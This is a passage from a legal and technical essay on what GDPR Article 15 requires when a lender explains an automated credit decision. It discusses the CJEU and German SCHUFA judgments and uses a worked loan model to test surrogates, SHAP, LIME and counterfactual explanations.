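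A general leaflet is therefore not enough once a person has been refused and asks for an explanation. Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, suggests giving system-level explanations before the decision and decision-level explanations after it. Paragraph 57 requires slightly more, because the person can also ask about the system after the decision. Loredan writes that the judgment "arguably" confirmed a right to an explanation, but that caution seems unnecessary for requests under Article 15. The Court did not say that an advance notice must explain individual decisions, and it is hard to see how one could.

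Under paragraphs 58 to 61, the explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex mathematical formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step will do, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The controller should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria behind the decision. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used. The complexity of the processing does not relieve the controller of its duty to explain.

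A bank with a large neural network therefore cannot answer an applicant by sending the parameters or by pleading that the model is too complicated to explain. Selbst and Powles had accepted in 2017 that this might rule out some technologies, since nobody can lawfully use a technology for such decisions if it cannot provide what the law requires, unless the law changes. The Court objected to the "mere communication" of a "complex" formula but did not forbid formulas, so the lender in the loan model could include its short rule in a letter that also explained it in words.

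The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, is slightly broader than paragraph 61. It says the person can understand which data the controller used "and how", while paragraph 61 mentions only which data. The press release is not binding, but the difference hardly matters because the controller has to describe the procedure anyway.

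Paragraph 62 comes closest to naming a method. Under it, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" that telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result is sufficiently transparent and intelligible. In the loan model, the lender could write that with no missed payments the applicant would have scored 60 and got the loan, and that with one address change instead of two the score would have been 55, still too low. These are counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) had proposed them, while keeping to the narrow view that Article 15 covers only the abstract logic of the processing.

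The word "could" leaves the matter to the national court, and "inter alia" allows for other ways of explaining. A controller does not have to provide counterfactuals, and might not pass even if it does. The paragraph is also limited to profiling like CK's. "Transparent and intelligible" describes the form of the information, and the Court of Justice did not say that information about variations can replace a description of the procedure and principles. A national court might read the paragraph more generously, but a lender that sent only counterfactuals would take a risk, since they do not describe how the model calculates anything.

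Paragraphs 63 to 65 deal with accuracy. CK's right to check that the company held correct data about her comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from the provision on the logic involved. If the company had withheld the profile that led to the refusal, she could demand that too under her general right of access. However, the difference between the real result and the one obtained by "equal weighting" falls within the "meaningful information" that the company owed her, so it had to explain how it arrived at the real result. This is the clearest support in the judgment for requiring an explanation to be true of the calculation actually used, not just easy to understand.

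The Court of Justice summed up the Vienna court's question as whether CK could demand an "exhaustive explanation", but its answer in paragraph 66 omits "exhaustive" and requires only that the controller explain "by means of relevant information". The Court did not go through the expert's list item by item, repeat the Advocate General's phrase about a causal link, or hold that people must be able to verify the explanation for themselves. A controller that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. We can therefore treat the truth of the explanation as a requirement of the Court, but verification by the applicant only as a recommendation of its Advocate General.

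### Six criteria

The Court interpreted a phrase and left the court in Vienna to apply it. Its reasoning contains six requirements that an assessor can check separately, although the Court did not present them as a checklist. The paragraph numbers in the table refer to the judgment.

| Criterion | Legal source | What would count as evidence | System or decision | The Court's words | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
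| Data | Article 15(1)(h); paragraph 61 | The data named in the explanation match the inputs on record for this person | Decision | The person can understand "which" personal data the controller used | The list must be complete |
| Procedure | Article 15(1)(h); paragraphs 43, 57 and 58 | The explanation states the factors, how they combine and any cut-off | System | "Procedure and principles"; "functioning of the mechanism" | Weights and interactions belong in it when they matter |
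| Actual application | Paragraphs 58, 61 and 65 | The description agrees with the outputs of the model version that made the decision | Both | "Actually applied" | How close the agreement must be, and how to measure it |
| Result | Paragraphs 56, 57 and 65 | The explanation leads from this person's data to this person's outcome | Decision | An explanation of "the result"; "the reasons which led to that decision" | It must leave no important step out |
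| Intelligibility | Article 12(1); paragraphs 50, 58 and 59 | Readers without technical training can say correctly what it means | Both | "Concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" | Tests with readers are the way to find out |
| Contestability | Article 22(3); paragraphs 55, 56 and 58 | The person can find something specific to challenge, if there is anything | Decision | The explanation exists to let people contest the decision effectively | This is a separate criterion, not just the purpose of the other five |

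Every entry in the evidence column is an inference. The Court did not say how to check an explanation, and another assessor could reasonably ask for different evidence. None of the criteria has a pass mark. Because the Court requires "relevant" information, an assessor has a reason to overlook a trivial omission, but no measure of what is trivial.

The inference about weights has some support in the opinion of the Advocate General, who asks the controller to describe the criteria "and their weighting". Extending the inference to interactions goes further, as neither the opinion nor the judgment mentions them. In the loan model, the lender would have refused the applicant at a score of 50 as well as at 40, so an assessor might decide that leaving out the extra deduction did not affect the result. If the cut-off were 45, the same omission would be serious, because the letter would imply a score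 of 50 and lead the applicant to expect a loan, when the real score of 40 meant a refusal.

The criteria of procedure, actual application and result are easy to confuse, but an explanation can meet some without meeting the others. If the lender replaced its model in March and refused the applicant in April, a letter describing the old model sets out a procedure, but not the one the lender applied. A letter that states the current rule correctly but omits the applicant's own data and score describes the procedure actually applied, but leaves the applicant to work out the result. A letter that says only "with no missed payments you would have got the loan" gives true information about the result but none about the procedure.

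Contestability has the weakest claim to be a separate criterion, because the Court of Justice presented it as the reason for giving an explanation. Still, it seems that an explanation could satisfy the other five criteria without giving the applicant enough to contest the decision. Suppose the lender explains accurately, in plain words, how two address changes and one missed payment led to a score of 40. The applicant has moved only once and suspects that a credit bureau has mixed up two people with the same name. If the letter does not give the addresses or the source of the entry, the applicant knows which kind of data the lender used but has little to put in a complaint. They could request a copy of the data separately, but an explanation that identified the entry would have been more useful.

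CK's case provides a rough test of the criteria, because an Austrian court had already found the company's answer inadequate. The answer partly meets the data criterion, since it named some socio-demographic data, and "equal weighting" describes a little of the procedure. It fails on actual application and on result, because it described a calculation that gave CK a very good score and did not explain the refusal. It was short and free of jargon, but a reader could not have said what it meant for the score. CK could hardly have used it to contest a bad assessment, since it described a good one. The criteria lead to the same conclusion as the court, but this was an easy case, and almost any sensible list would have done the same. They would be much harder to apply to an explanation that was nearly right.

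A controller cannot meet all six criteria before it makes a decision. In a notice under Article 13, it can state the categories of data and describe in plain language the procedure that the system in use actually follows, but there is no individual result yet to explain or contest. If an applicant makes a request under Article 15 after a refusal, all six criteria apply. A lender could reuse its notice for the system-level part of the answer if the model had not changed since.

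Article 15(1)(h) also requires information about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing, so meeting the six criteria does not fulfil all of the controller's duties under it. The Article 29 Working Party thought controllers should illustrate this information with "real, tangible examples". The Court of Justice noted this as context, but the Vienna court had not asked about it. The lender in the loan model might therefore also have to tell the applicant what a low score means for them, such as an automatic refusal.

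The criteria also do not test whether the decision was justified, because the Court required the controller to explain the procedure, principles and reasons that led to the result, but not to show that the reasons were good. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that a right to explanation in credit scoring should include a legal justification, because technical explanations often fail to give consumers anything they can act on. The argument has some force, since an applicant who learns that they lost 15 points for moving house may reasonably want to know why a lender should care. However, a lender that explains the extra 10-point deduction accurately and clearly can meet all six criteria even if the deduction is indefensible, and the applicant would then know exactly what to contest.

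## Testing a description of the whole system

A lender can describe its system before anyone applies for a loan, and an assessor can judge that description without knowing who the applicants are. Of the six criteria, data and procedure matter most at this stage. The description should name the kinds of personal data the model uses and state what the factors are, how they combine and what the cut-off is. A lender might offer a scorecard, a surrogate model or a ranking of the most important inputs. An assessor should find out early whether the lender makes its decisions with the scorecard it publishes or only uses the scorecard to describe another model.

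### When the scorecard is the rule

A model is inherently interpretable if people can follow its calculation from the model itself, without a second model to describe it. Points-based scorecards, short lists of if-then rules and small decision trees qualify. So do generalised additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results. The loan model is also interpretable, because its whole rule fits on one line.

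Checking the procedure of such a model mostly means reading it. If the lender publishes the table of scores and the cut-off of 60, applicants can see how the factors combine, including the interaction. The data criterion takes more care, because "address changes" is itself calculated from other data. Someone had to decide how many years to look back, and whether a student who moves away and then returns has moved once or twice. With one missed payment, that student scores 55 if the lender counts one move and 40 if it counts two.

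Specialists use the term "feature engineering" for this conversion of raw records into model inputs. The expert in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* wanted the company to disclose this step, and the SAFE Finance Blog distinguishes it from the "global explanation" of how the model turns its inputs into a score. A scorecard that doesn't define its inputs is an incomplete description, even if all its numbers are correct.

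### Fitting a surrogate and measuring its fidelity

If the model is too large to read, the lender can fit a surrogate to it. The developers collect inputs x₁ to xₙ, usually from past applicants, run the model f on each and record the outputs. They then choose a simple form for the surrogate g, such as a fixed number of points per missed payment and per address change, and adjust its numbers to make the average of (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² small. This resembles ordinary training, except that the target is the model's output instead of whether the borrower repaid, so g can match f closely even if f predicts repayment poorly.

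Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's, preferably measured on cases that the developers did not use for fitting. Decision fidelity is the share of cases in which both give the same decision, approval or refusal. For scores, developers often report the average error in points, or R², which is 1 for a perfect match. R² equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the model's scores from their mean.

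The loan model shows how far these measures can diverge. One surrogate is the additive card 70 − 10m − 5a, which is the real rule without the interaction. Another is the card that minimises squared error over the twelve cells of the score table, about 73.2 − 12.5m − 7.7a.

| | 70 − 10m − 5a | 73.2 − 12.5m − 7.7a |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the loan model | 12 of 12 cells | 11 of 12 cells |
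| Exactly the right score | 8 of 12 cells | None |
| Average error | 3.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Largest error | 10 points | 5.3 points |
| R² | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Score for the applicant (really 40) | 50 | 45.3 |

The additive card predicts every approval and refusal correctly, but its score is 10 points too high for anyone with at least one missed payment and two or more address changes. The card with the better R² gets one decision wrong. It gives 57.8 to an applicant with a clean payment record and two address changes, whom the lender would score at exactly 60 and approve. An assessor therefore learns very little from a lender's report of "95 per cent fidelity" unless the lender also says what it measured.

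These figures also depend on who the applicants are. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 applicants fall into the four cells that the additive card gets wrong. The card then gives the right score to 95 per cent of people, with an average error of half a point, but it is still 10 points out for each of those 50. Because a low average error can hide a group for whom the description is always false, an assessor should ask for the largest errors and which applicants they affect. The number of wrong decisions also depends on the cut-off. If the lender lowered it from 60 to 45, the card would get two of the twelve decisions wrong, although neither the model nor the card had changed.

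### Whether the additive card states the procedure

There is a reasonable case for accepting the additive card. The applicant wanted a loan, the card correctly predicts who gets one, and the Court of Justice asked for relevant information, not an exhaustive account.

But the card omits one of the lender's steps, so it does not state the lender's procedure even though it predicts the outcome. In CK's case, the company had to explain the difference between her actual result and the one that "equal weighting" would have produced, and the additive card leaves a similar difference unexplained. The objection is even stronger for a credit agency, because its score can itself be the automated decision, as in the SCHUFA judgment. In that case, a card that gives 50 instead of 40 gets the decision wrong.

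The card should therefore fail the procedure criterion if the lender presents it as how it calculates scores. It could perhaps pass as a guide to who gets a loan, if the lender labels it as one and states the cut-off. Since this lender has the whole rule on paper, it would do better to add a sentence about the extra deduction. A lender with a large neural network may not know that the interaction exists, and perfect decision fidelity would not reveal it.

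A surrogate can also score well on fidelity while misstating which data the model uses. Suppose that nearly all the lender's applicants with several address changes are under 30. A surrogate built on missed payments and age would imitate the model quite well, but an explanation based on it would wrongly say that the lender used applicants' ages. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, suspected this kind of error in a well-known analysis of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and inferred that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin pointed out that COMPAS might have depended only on age and criminal history, in ways that the simple model could not capture. An assessor should therefore compare the surrogate's inputs with the model's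 before considering any fidelity score.

### Rankings of importance

A global importance ranking lists the inputs by how much they affect the outputs on average. It can meet the data criterion if it covers every input. It does poorly on the procedure criterion because it can leave out the direction of an effect, the number of points, how the inputs combine and the cut-off.

Ranking factors by their average effect can mislead. In the loan model, one missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 10 points and one address change lowers it by 5. If 10 of 100 applicants have only a missed payment, 60 have only an address change, and 30 have neither, the average reductions are 1 point for missed payments and 3 for address changes. The ranking puts address changes first, even though a missed payment lowers the score twice as much. If 40 applicants had a missed payment the following year and the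 other 60 had an address change, the averages would be 4 and 3, and the order would reverse with no change to the rule. The ranking depends on both the model and its applicants, and nobody can separate their effects without more information.

### Four judgments from Karlsruhe

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, recently judged similar descriptions. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one case, in which SCHUFA sent a man a table of all the scores it had given its customers about him over the previous twelve months. The table, sent in October 2023, rated each type of data on a scale from "++" to "–". SCHUFA also gave him a "base score" of 20.22 per cent. The probabilities that he would pay ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent in reports to a single bank, and SCHUFA did not explain the variation.

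*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) lists the types of data. One type covers the person's date of birth, their sex and how many addresses they have given to firms. Others cover past defaults, credit applications in the previous year, the amount of credit in use and the length of the credit history. The parties disagreed about how far each type entered the score.

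In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to state the weighting of the criteria that most influenced the score and to explain how much the score meant. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside what Dresden had decided against SCHUFA in four parallel judgments (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25, summarised in its press release 198/2026). All four cases go back to Dresden for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

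SCHUFA won its appeals mainly because the Dresden court had not asked whether anyone relied on the scores. The Federal Court accepted that calculating a score is a decision and that SCHUFA does it automatically. But it held, in line with the SCHUFA judgment, that a score significantly affects a person only if a third party draws strongly on it. This casts doubt on any right to an explanation of the base score, because SCHUFA says it calculates that score only to inform the person concerned and never passes it on. The Dresden court now has to establish whether that is true.

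The Federal Court also made reliance much easier to prove. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliate, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. Six higher regional courts had demanded more from claimants. Like Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the Federal Court requires an actual decision, but a German consumer with a refusal letter can now meet that condition without knowing how the bank reached its decision. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people have to suffer a disadvantage before they may learn how SCHUFA weights their data. This criticism is fair because a description of the whole system would be most useful to someone who has not applied yet.

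Where the duty applies, the Federal Court found SCHUFA's 2023 letter inadequate. According to Pfitzer, SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weights the types of data against one another. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. SCHUFA need not go into more detail than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires, but a general appeal to trade secrets does not excuse it. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the administrative court in Wiesbaden had reached a similar view in November 2025, in a case about a score of 85.96 per cent.

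The judgments resolve many questions about importance rankings. A list of data types with plus and minus signs is similar to an importance ranking, and the Federal Court wants the weights and the reasons behind the signs. If the lender in the loan model wrote "payment history: –, address history: –", the applicant could not tell whether their score was 55 or 40.

But a weight for each type of data is also incomplete. In the loan model, how much a second address change counts against applicants depends on their payment record, so no single weight can describe its effect. If a model has interactions this large, an assessor should expect the controller to mention them.

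The Federal Court also found Dresden's order too vague where it referred to the criteria that influence the score "most strongly" and to the score's "significance". Nobody enforcing the order could have known whether it required the top two criteria or the top ten. An assessor testing a ranking has the same problem and can avoid it by setting a rule beforehand, for example that the description must cover every input that can change a score by 5 points or more.

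### A number for every datum

The regional court in Bayreuth had been more exacting in its judgment of 29 April 2025 (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*). The claimant had applied to several banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused. For each score sent to those banks, the court ordered SCHUFA to name the stored data it had used and to state what the score would have been without each item. If several similar items made no difference individually, SCHUFA had to remove them together and report the combined effect. The court also awarded the claimant €3,000 for the feeling of powerlessness that the opaque scoring had caused.

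The rule on similar items is needed because effects reported one item at a time can mislead. If a model deducted a flat 20 points for two or more address changes, removing any one of a person's three changes would not alter their score. Without the rule, SCHUFA could truthfully report that each change had zero effect, even though together they had lowered the score by 20 points.

The applicant in the loan model would score 60 without the missed payment, and also 60 without the address changes. Each factor seems to lower the score by 20 points, which adds up to 40, but the applicant's score is only 30 points below the starting value of 70. The extra 10 points appear because the interaction between the two factors, worth 10 points, is counted twice. A reader who knows the starting value can therefore detect an interaction that a plain list of weights would not show.

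The Bayreuth order is stricter than the Federal Court's standard because it requires a number for every item, and an assessor with access to the model can recompute each one. However, the court did not define how to leave an item out. Setting the number of address changes to zero gives 60, but replacing it with an average of one gives 55. The numbers also describe only how the model behaves near one person's data, not the whole system. The court did not want a description of the whole system because it thought a mathematical derivation would be useless to the claimant and interesting mainly to people seeking SCHUFA's trade secrets.

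Both courts could demand only what the claimants had asked for, and neither had to decide whether the criteria were sensible. In Bayreuth the claimant also wanted SCHUFA to stop using certain data. The court saw no reason to exclude the number of previous addresses, because SCHUFA had said, and the claimant had not disputed, that creditors often cannot reach people who move frequently, or do not get paid by them.

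### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

By the time the Federal Court ruled, SCHUFA was already replacing the scores in dispute. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reported in March 2026 that consumers would be able to calculate the new score themselves. It runs from 100 to 999 points and has twelve criteria, and SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent score of its kind in the world. Each criterion earns points, and the total is the score (Biallo, 2026). Payment defaults count most, and having none earns at most 264 points, according to Expatica. Other criteria include the age of the oldest bank account and credit card, the time spent at the current address, and recent enquiries for financial products.

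If the score is this sum, the published points give the full procedure and nobody needs a surrogate model. An assessor can check the data criterion against the twelve named inputs, add up the points for a sample of people and compare the totals with the scores that companies received. Any difference would show an error or an undisclosed step. This puts the assessor in a far better position than the man with the 2023 letter.

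An explanation of the score still covers only part of a lender's decision. Someone with 695 points can verify the total without learning whether the bank required 650 or 700, or whether it combined the score with its own model. The cut-off is part of the procedure, and only the bank can supply it. Hubrig also notes that the changeover has been gradual, so an assessor needs to know which score the company used.

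Consumers seem to find the new score less clear than SCHUFA does. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints from March to May 2026 for *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). Some people had asked why their rating had dropped and received only general information. One had more than €300,000 in liquid assets, no debts and a score of 695. Another asked what a flat had to do with personal finances. The federation selected striking cases and says they do not show how common such problems are. Several complaints are about whether the criteria are fair, which even a perfect description of the procedure would not settle.

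### Section 37a

Since 20 November 2026 Germany has also had a specific provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. Parliament passed it in the law implementing the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. According to vzbv, it is the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany. Vzbv says that the section sets requirements for transparency and for the data that scores may use, and that individuals still enforce their rights under the GDPR.

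Limits on data are unusually definite to check, because a prohibited input is either in the model or not, but an assessor must still interpret which inputs are prohibited. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, objected in February that the draft banned the use of address data without exception. Such a ban clearly covers judging people by their neighbourhood. It is less clear whether it covers how many times they have moved or how many years they have spent at one address, and the Bayreuth court had already doubted that "address data" includes the number of past addresses. If the ban covers these too, the loan model would be unlawful as a credit score however well the lender described it, and SCHUFA might have to drop one of its twelve criteria.

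The transparency rules matter most for information that the GDPR does not require. Blasek (2025) discusses an earlier draft of section 37a, which lapsed with the previous parliament and dealt with the weighting of criteria and the significance of the score. The Federal Court found no right in the GDPR to an explanation of a score's significance, and Pfitzer suggests that new legislation covers this. An agency could explain a score's significance by stating how many people with the same score later paid. If it told the applicant that 80 in 100 people with a score of 40 repay, an assessor could compare this with the records. That would test whether the score predicts repayment, which none of the six criteria does.

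### Starting with a model people can read

SCHUFA's change of method is relevant to an older debate about whether anyone should use an opaque model for such decisions at all. Rudin argued in 2019 that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model and make the original unnecessary. When the decision concerns bail or a loan, those mistakes harm somebody. Rudin also denied that simple models are generally less accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table. Many different models often predict about equally well on the same data, so there is a good chance that people can understand at least one of them.

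With a cut-off of 60, for example, the additive card gives the same decision as the loan model in every cell, so the lender could adopt the card as its actual rule without changing any outcome. The applicant's score would then actually be 50, and the short description would be true.

The usual reply is that accuracy protects people too. If a simpler model were half a percentage point less accurate, a lender with 100,000 applicants a year would make 500 more wrong decisions, including refusing some people who would have repaid. With a cut-off of 45, the additive card would approve people with one missed payment and two or three address changes, whom the loan model refuses. If the interaction reflects a real risk, some of those borrowers would end up with debts they could not pay.

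Researchers can measure how much accuracy a readable model loses, and for tabular data the loss is often small. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven commonly used machine learning methods on twenty datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The gap may widen again as opaque methods improve. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2025 that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, clearly outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The argument for readable models is also weaker for free text, such as payment descriptions on a bank statement, because free text has no ready-made inputs to which a scorecard could assign points.

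The GDPR does not require a lender to choose a readable model. But a lender that justifies an opaque model by its accuracy should be able to show how both kinds perform when trained on the same records. SCHUFA's decision to score most adults in Germany on twelve criteria makes it harder to assume that a readable model would be useless. If the two perform about equally, the lender has to fit and defend a surrogate for very little gain in accuracy.

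## Testing an explanation of one decision

A published scorecard shows how a lender scores everyone, but the applicant in the loan model wants to know why one missed payment and two address changes led to a score of 40 and a refusal. To meet the result criterion, the lender's answer must include every important step from this applicant's data to the outcome.

Developers usually explain a single decision with feature attributions, which divide the model's score among the inputs, or with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have led to a different decision.

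### Dividing 30 points between two facts

Somebody with no missed payments and no address changes would score 70, 30 points more than the applicant. An attribution has to divide those 30 points between the missed payments and the address changes. This is awkward because the lender's rule deducts 10 of them for having both on file, and a clean record on either would have avoided that deduction.

Game theorists know the problem in another form, in which several players earn a sum together and have to divide it. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed letting the players join one at a time, noting how much the total changes as each one joins, and averaging these changes over every possible order. SHAP applies the idea to models, with the inputs as players and the output as the sum. For a model with n inputs, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the Shapley value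 of input i as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

With two inputs, each fraction is one half. The baseline, m = 0 and a = 0, scores 70. Adding the missed payment alone gives 60, as does adding the two address changes alone, and adding both gives 40. The missed payment therefore lowers the score by 10 points if added first and by 20 if added second, an average of 15. The same calculation gives 15 for the address changes. Each fact receives −15, and together they account for the full 30-point drop. Shapley's method splits the extra 10-point deduction for having both evenly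 between them, whereas the Bayreuth court's method counts it twice.

The lender could now write that it started from 70 points, took off 15 for the missed payment and 15 for the address changes, and refused the loan because the remaining 40 was below 60. This explanation leads from the data to the outcome, and the applicant can check the arithmetic. But the lender's rule deducts 10 points three times, not 15 twice, and the letter leaves out that the last deduction applies only when both facts are on file.

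The omission can mislead the applicant about the result. A clean payment record would have raised the score from 40 to 60 and secured the loan. But an applicant who reads that the missed payment lowered the score by 15 points will probably add 15 to 40, get 55, and conclude that the lender would have refused the loan anyway. That reasoning would be correct if the lender used the rule 70 − 15m − 7.5a, which produces the same attribution for this person. So the applicant cannot tell from the attribution which of the two rules the lender used, even though the missed payment is decisive under only one of them.

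Shapley interaction values, a newer variant, report joint effects separately. For the loan model they would be −10 for the missed payment, −10 for the address changes and −10 for the combination, which matches the lender's own steps. But a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs, so the lender would have to decide which were worth mentioning.

### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

The formula does not set the baseline. If the lender compares the applicant with somebody who has moved once and never missed a payment, the starting score is 65. The missed payment lowers the score by 10 points if it is added first (from 65 to 55) and by 20 if it is added second (from 60 to 40), so its average attribution is still −15. The second address change lowers the score by 5 points if it is added first and by 15 if it is added second, so the attribution for address changes is now −10.

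The table repeats the calculation for each of the four combinations of inputs that the lender approves.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Missed payment | Address changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0, a = 0 | 70 | −15 | −15 |
| m = 0, a = 1 | 65 | −15 | −10 |
| m = 0, a = 2 | 60 | −20 | 0 |
| m = 1, a = 0 | 60 | 0 | −20 |

Every row has the same model, applicant and decision, but the lender could truthfully report that the missed payment explains everything and the address explains nothing, or the reverse, depending on which approved customer it picks for comparison.

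Averaging over many people still requires choosing which people to include. SHAP usually fills the missing inputs with values from a background sample, such as past applicants, which amounts to averaging the attributions over everyone in the sample. If the four baselines in the table were equally common, the missed payment would receive −12.5 and the address changes −11.25. A lender whose customers seldom move would get different numbers from the same rule. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that using zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

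Approved applicants are arguably the right comparison, because a person who asks about a refusal wants to know what separated them from the people who got the loan. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses this comparison for the reasons that lenders give for refusals. It also acknowledges that the choice does not follow from Shapley's rule, and that the calculation cannot establish whether the reference is appropriate. All four baselines in the table are approved applicants, so this restriction would still leave the lender a good deal of freedom in choosing a baseline.

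The same paper sorts a credit model's inputs into six groups and attributes points to each group. Grouping keeps the sum manageable, at 64 model evaluations per reference, but it weakens the explanation on the data criterion. An applicant who sees a large number for revolving credit cannot tell whether the balance was too high or the credit limit too low, and someone who suspects a wrong entry needs to know which of the two it was.

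The attributions also depend on which output they explain. The figures so far explain the score, but the lender could instead explain the decision, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. Against the baseline with no missed payments and no address changes, the missed payment and the address changes each receive −½, because a refusal requires both. Against the baseline with one address change, the missed payment receives −1 and the address changes receive 0, because the missed payment now causes a refusal by itself. Attributions for the decision are arguably closer to what the applicant asked about, but they change even more with the baseline.

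The Court of Justice did not mention baselines, so no legal rule specifies which one to use. An assessor can still insist that the lender state the baseline, its score, the cut-off and the reason for the comparison. Without these, "the missed payment lowered your score by 15 points" is incomplete rather than false, and nobody could recompute the figure.

### A straight line near one person

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) doesn't need a baseline, but it requires a different choice. It builds a surrogate that approximates the model only near one person's data. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines LIME as sampling points around that data, collecting the model's output at each, and fitting a linear regression to them. The regression gives each input a weight, which estimates how the output changes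 when that input increases by one.

The loan model is small enough to do this by hand. The neighbourhood is everyone within one missed payment and one address change of the applicant, which gives nine equally weighted cells of the score table. The best straight-line fit deducts about 13.3 points per missed payment and 8.3 per address change. If the sample includes only people with one or two missed payments and two or three address changes, the fit deducts 10 and 5. All of these people already have the extra deduction, so it doesn't affect the fitted deductions.

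LIME also does worse than SHAP on the result criterion because its fitted line does not have to pass through the applicant's score. The line fitted to all nine cells puts the applicant at 45.6 instead of 40, so a letter that used it would leave 5.6 points unexplained. Exact Shapley values avoid this problem because they always add up to the difference between the baseline score and the applicant's.

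In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell doubted that such simple local models suit lay readers. A developer has to trade off how closely the model fits, how easy it is to understand and how large a neighbourhood it covers. Wachter and her colleagues knew of no work on how to explain those limits usefully to the public.

### How often attributions disagree

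Krishna and colleagues gave the problem its usual name, the disagreement problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that they compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the inputs in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

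More recent studies of credit data also found disagreement between explanation methods. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP's and LIME's overall rankings of inputs for credit risk. Eight inputs appeared in both top tens, but their order was only weakly correlated (0.43), and in so short a list that correlation could be due to chance. Home ownership ranked first in LIME and eleventh in SHAP. In its case studies, *XALIGN* (2026) found that the effects reported by LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes differed in direction as well as size. The methods agreed much more closely on some inputs, including loan length and amount, in German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan records.

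Two methods can disagree even when both work correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share the same baseline, output and way of filling in missing inputs. Otherwise they calculate different quantities, which need not match. In the loan model, for example, −10, −13.3, −15 and −20 are all correctly calculated numbers for the applicant's missed payment. But to the applicant, a letter that contains one of the four will look like a statement about the decision rather than one of several possible measurements.

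Disagreement between two runs of the same method is harder to excuse. Calculating Shapley values exactly for n inputs means evaluating 2ⁿ combinations for each baseline, more than a million for 20 inputs, so SHAP programs usually estimate them from samples. Hwang and colleagues ran the same SHAP procedure five times on the same trained models and the same people, with a fresh background sample of 100 people each time. In one German Credit case where the model was highly confident, the first run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. The second ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest, so an applicant could have received either list.

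That example is extreme, but the averages are not reassuring either. In explanations of a neural network called an FT-Transformer on a larger set of 45,000 credit records, two runs gave different leading inputs in 43 per cent of comparisons. On German Credit, the leading input stayed the same in about 96 per cent of runs, although the rest of the top three varied more. The values assigned to the inputs usually changed little, but when several are nearly equal, a small shift can reorder them and completely change a list of "main reasons".

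A lender can make its explanations repeatable by always using the same background sample, but this only hides their dependence on the sample. Hwang and colleagues tested a method that replaces the background with a few typical cases. Its results varied far less between runs, but on the larger dataset its top three inputs differed substantially from those obtained with the full background in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Repeating the explanation with different samples is a better check, and it should be practical for one refused applicant, since the researchers needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to explain 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds each.

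Preparing the data differently can change the numbers too. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept a classifier fixed and replaced exact ages with age bands. Among cases whose predicted class stayed the same, SHAP's figure for age changed substantially in 45 to 94 per cent, depending on the set-up, but the ranking of inputs hardly changed. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so an assessor cannot assume that rankings are always more stable than numbers, or the reverse. When Patel repeated the calculation, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP.

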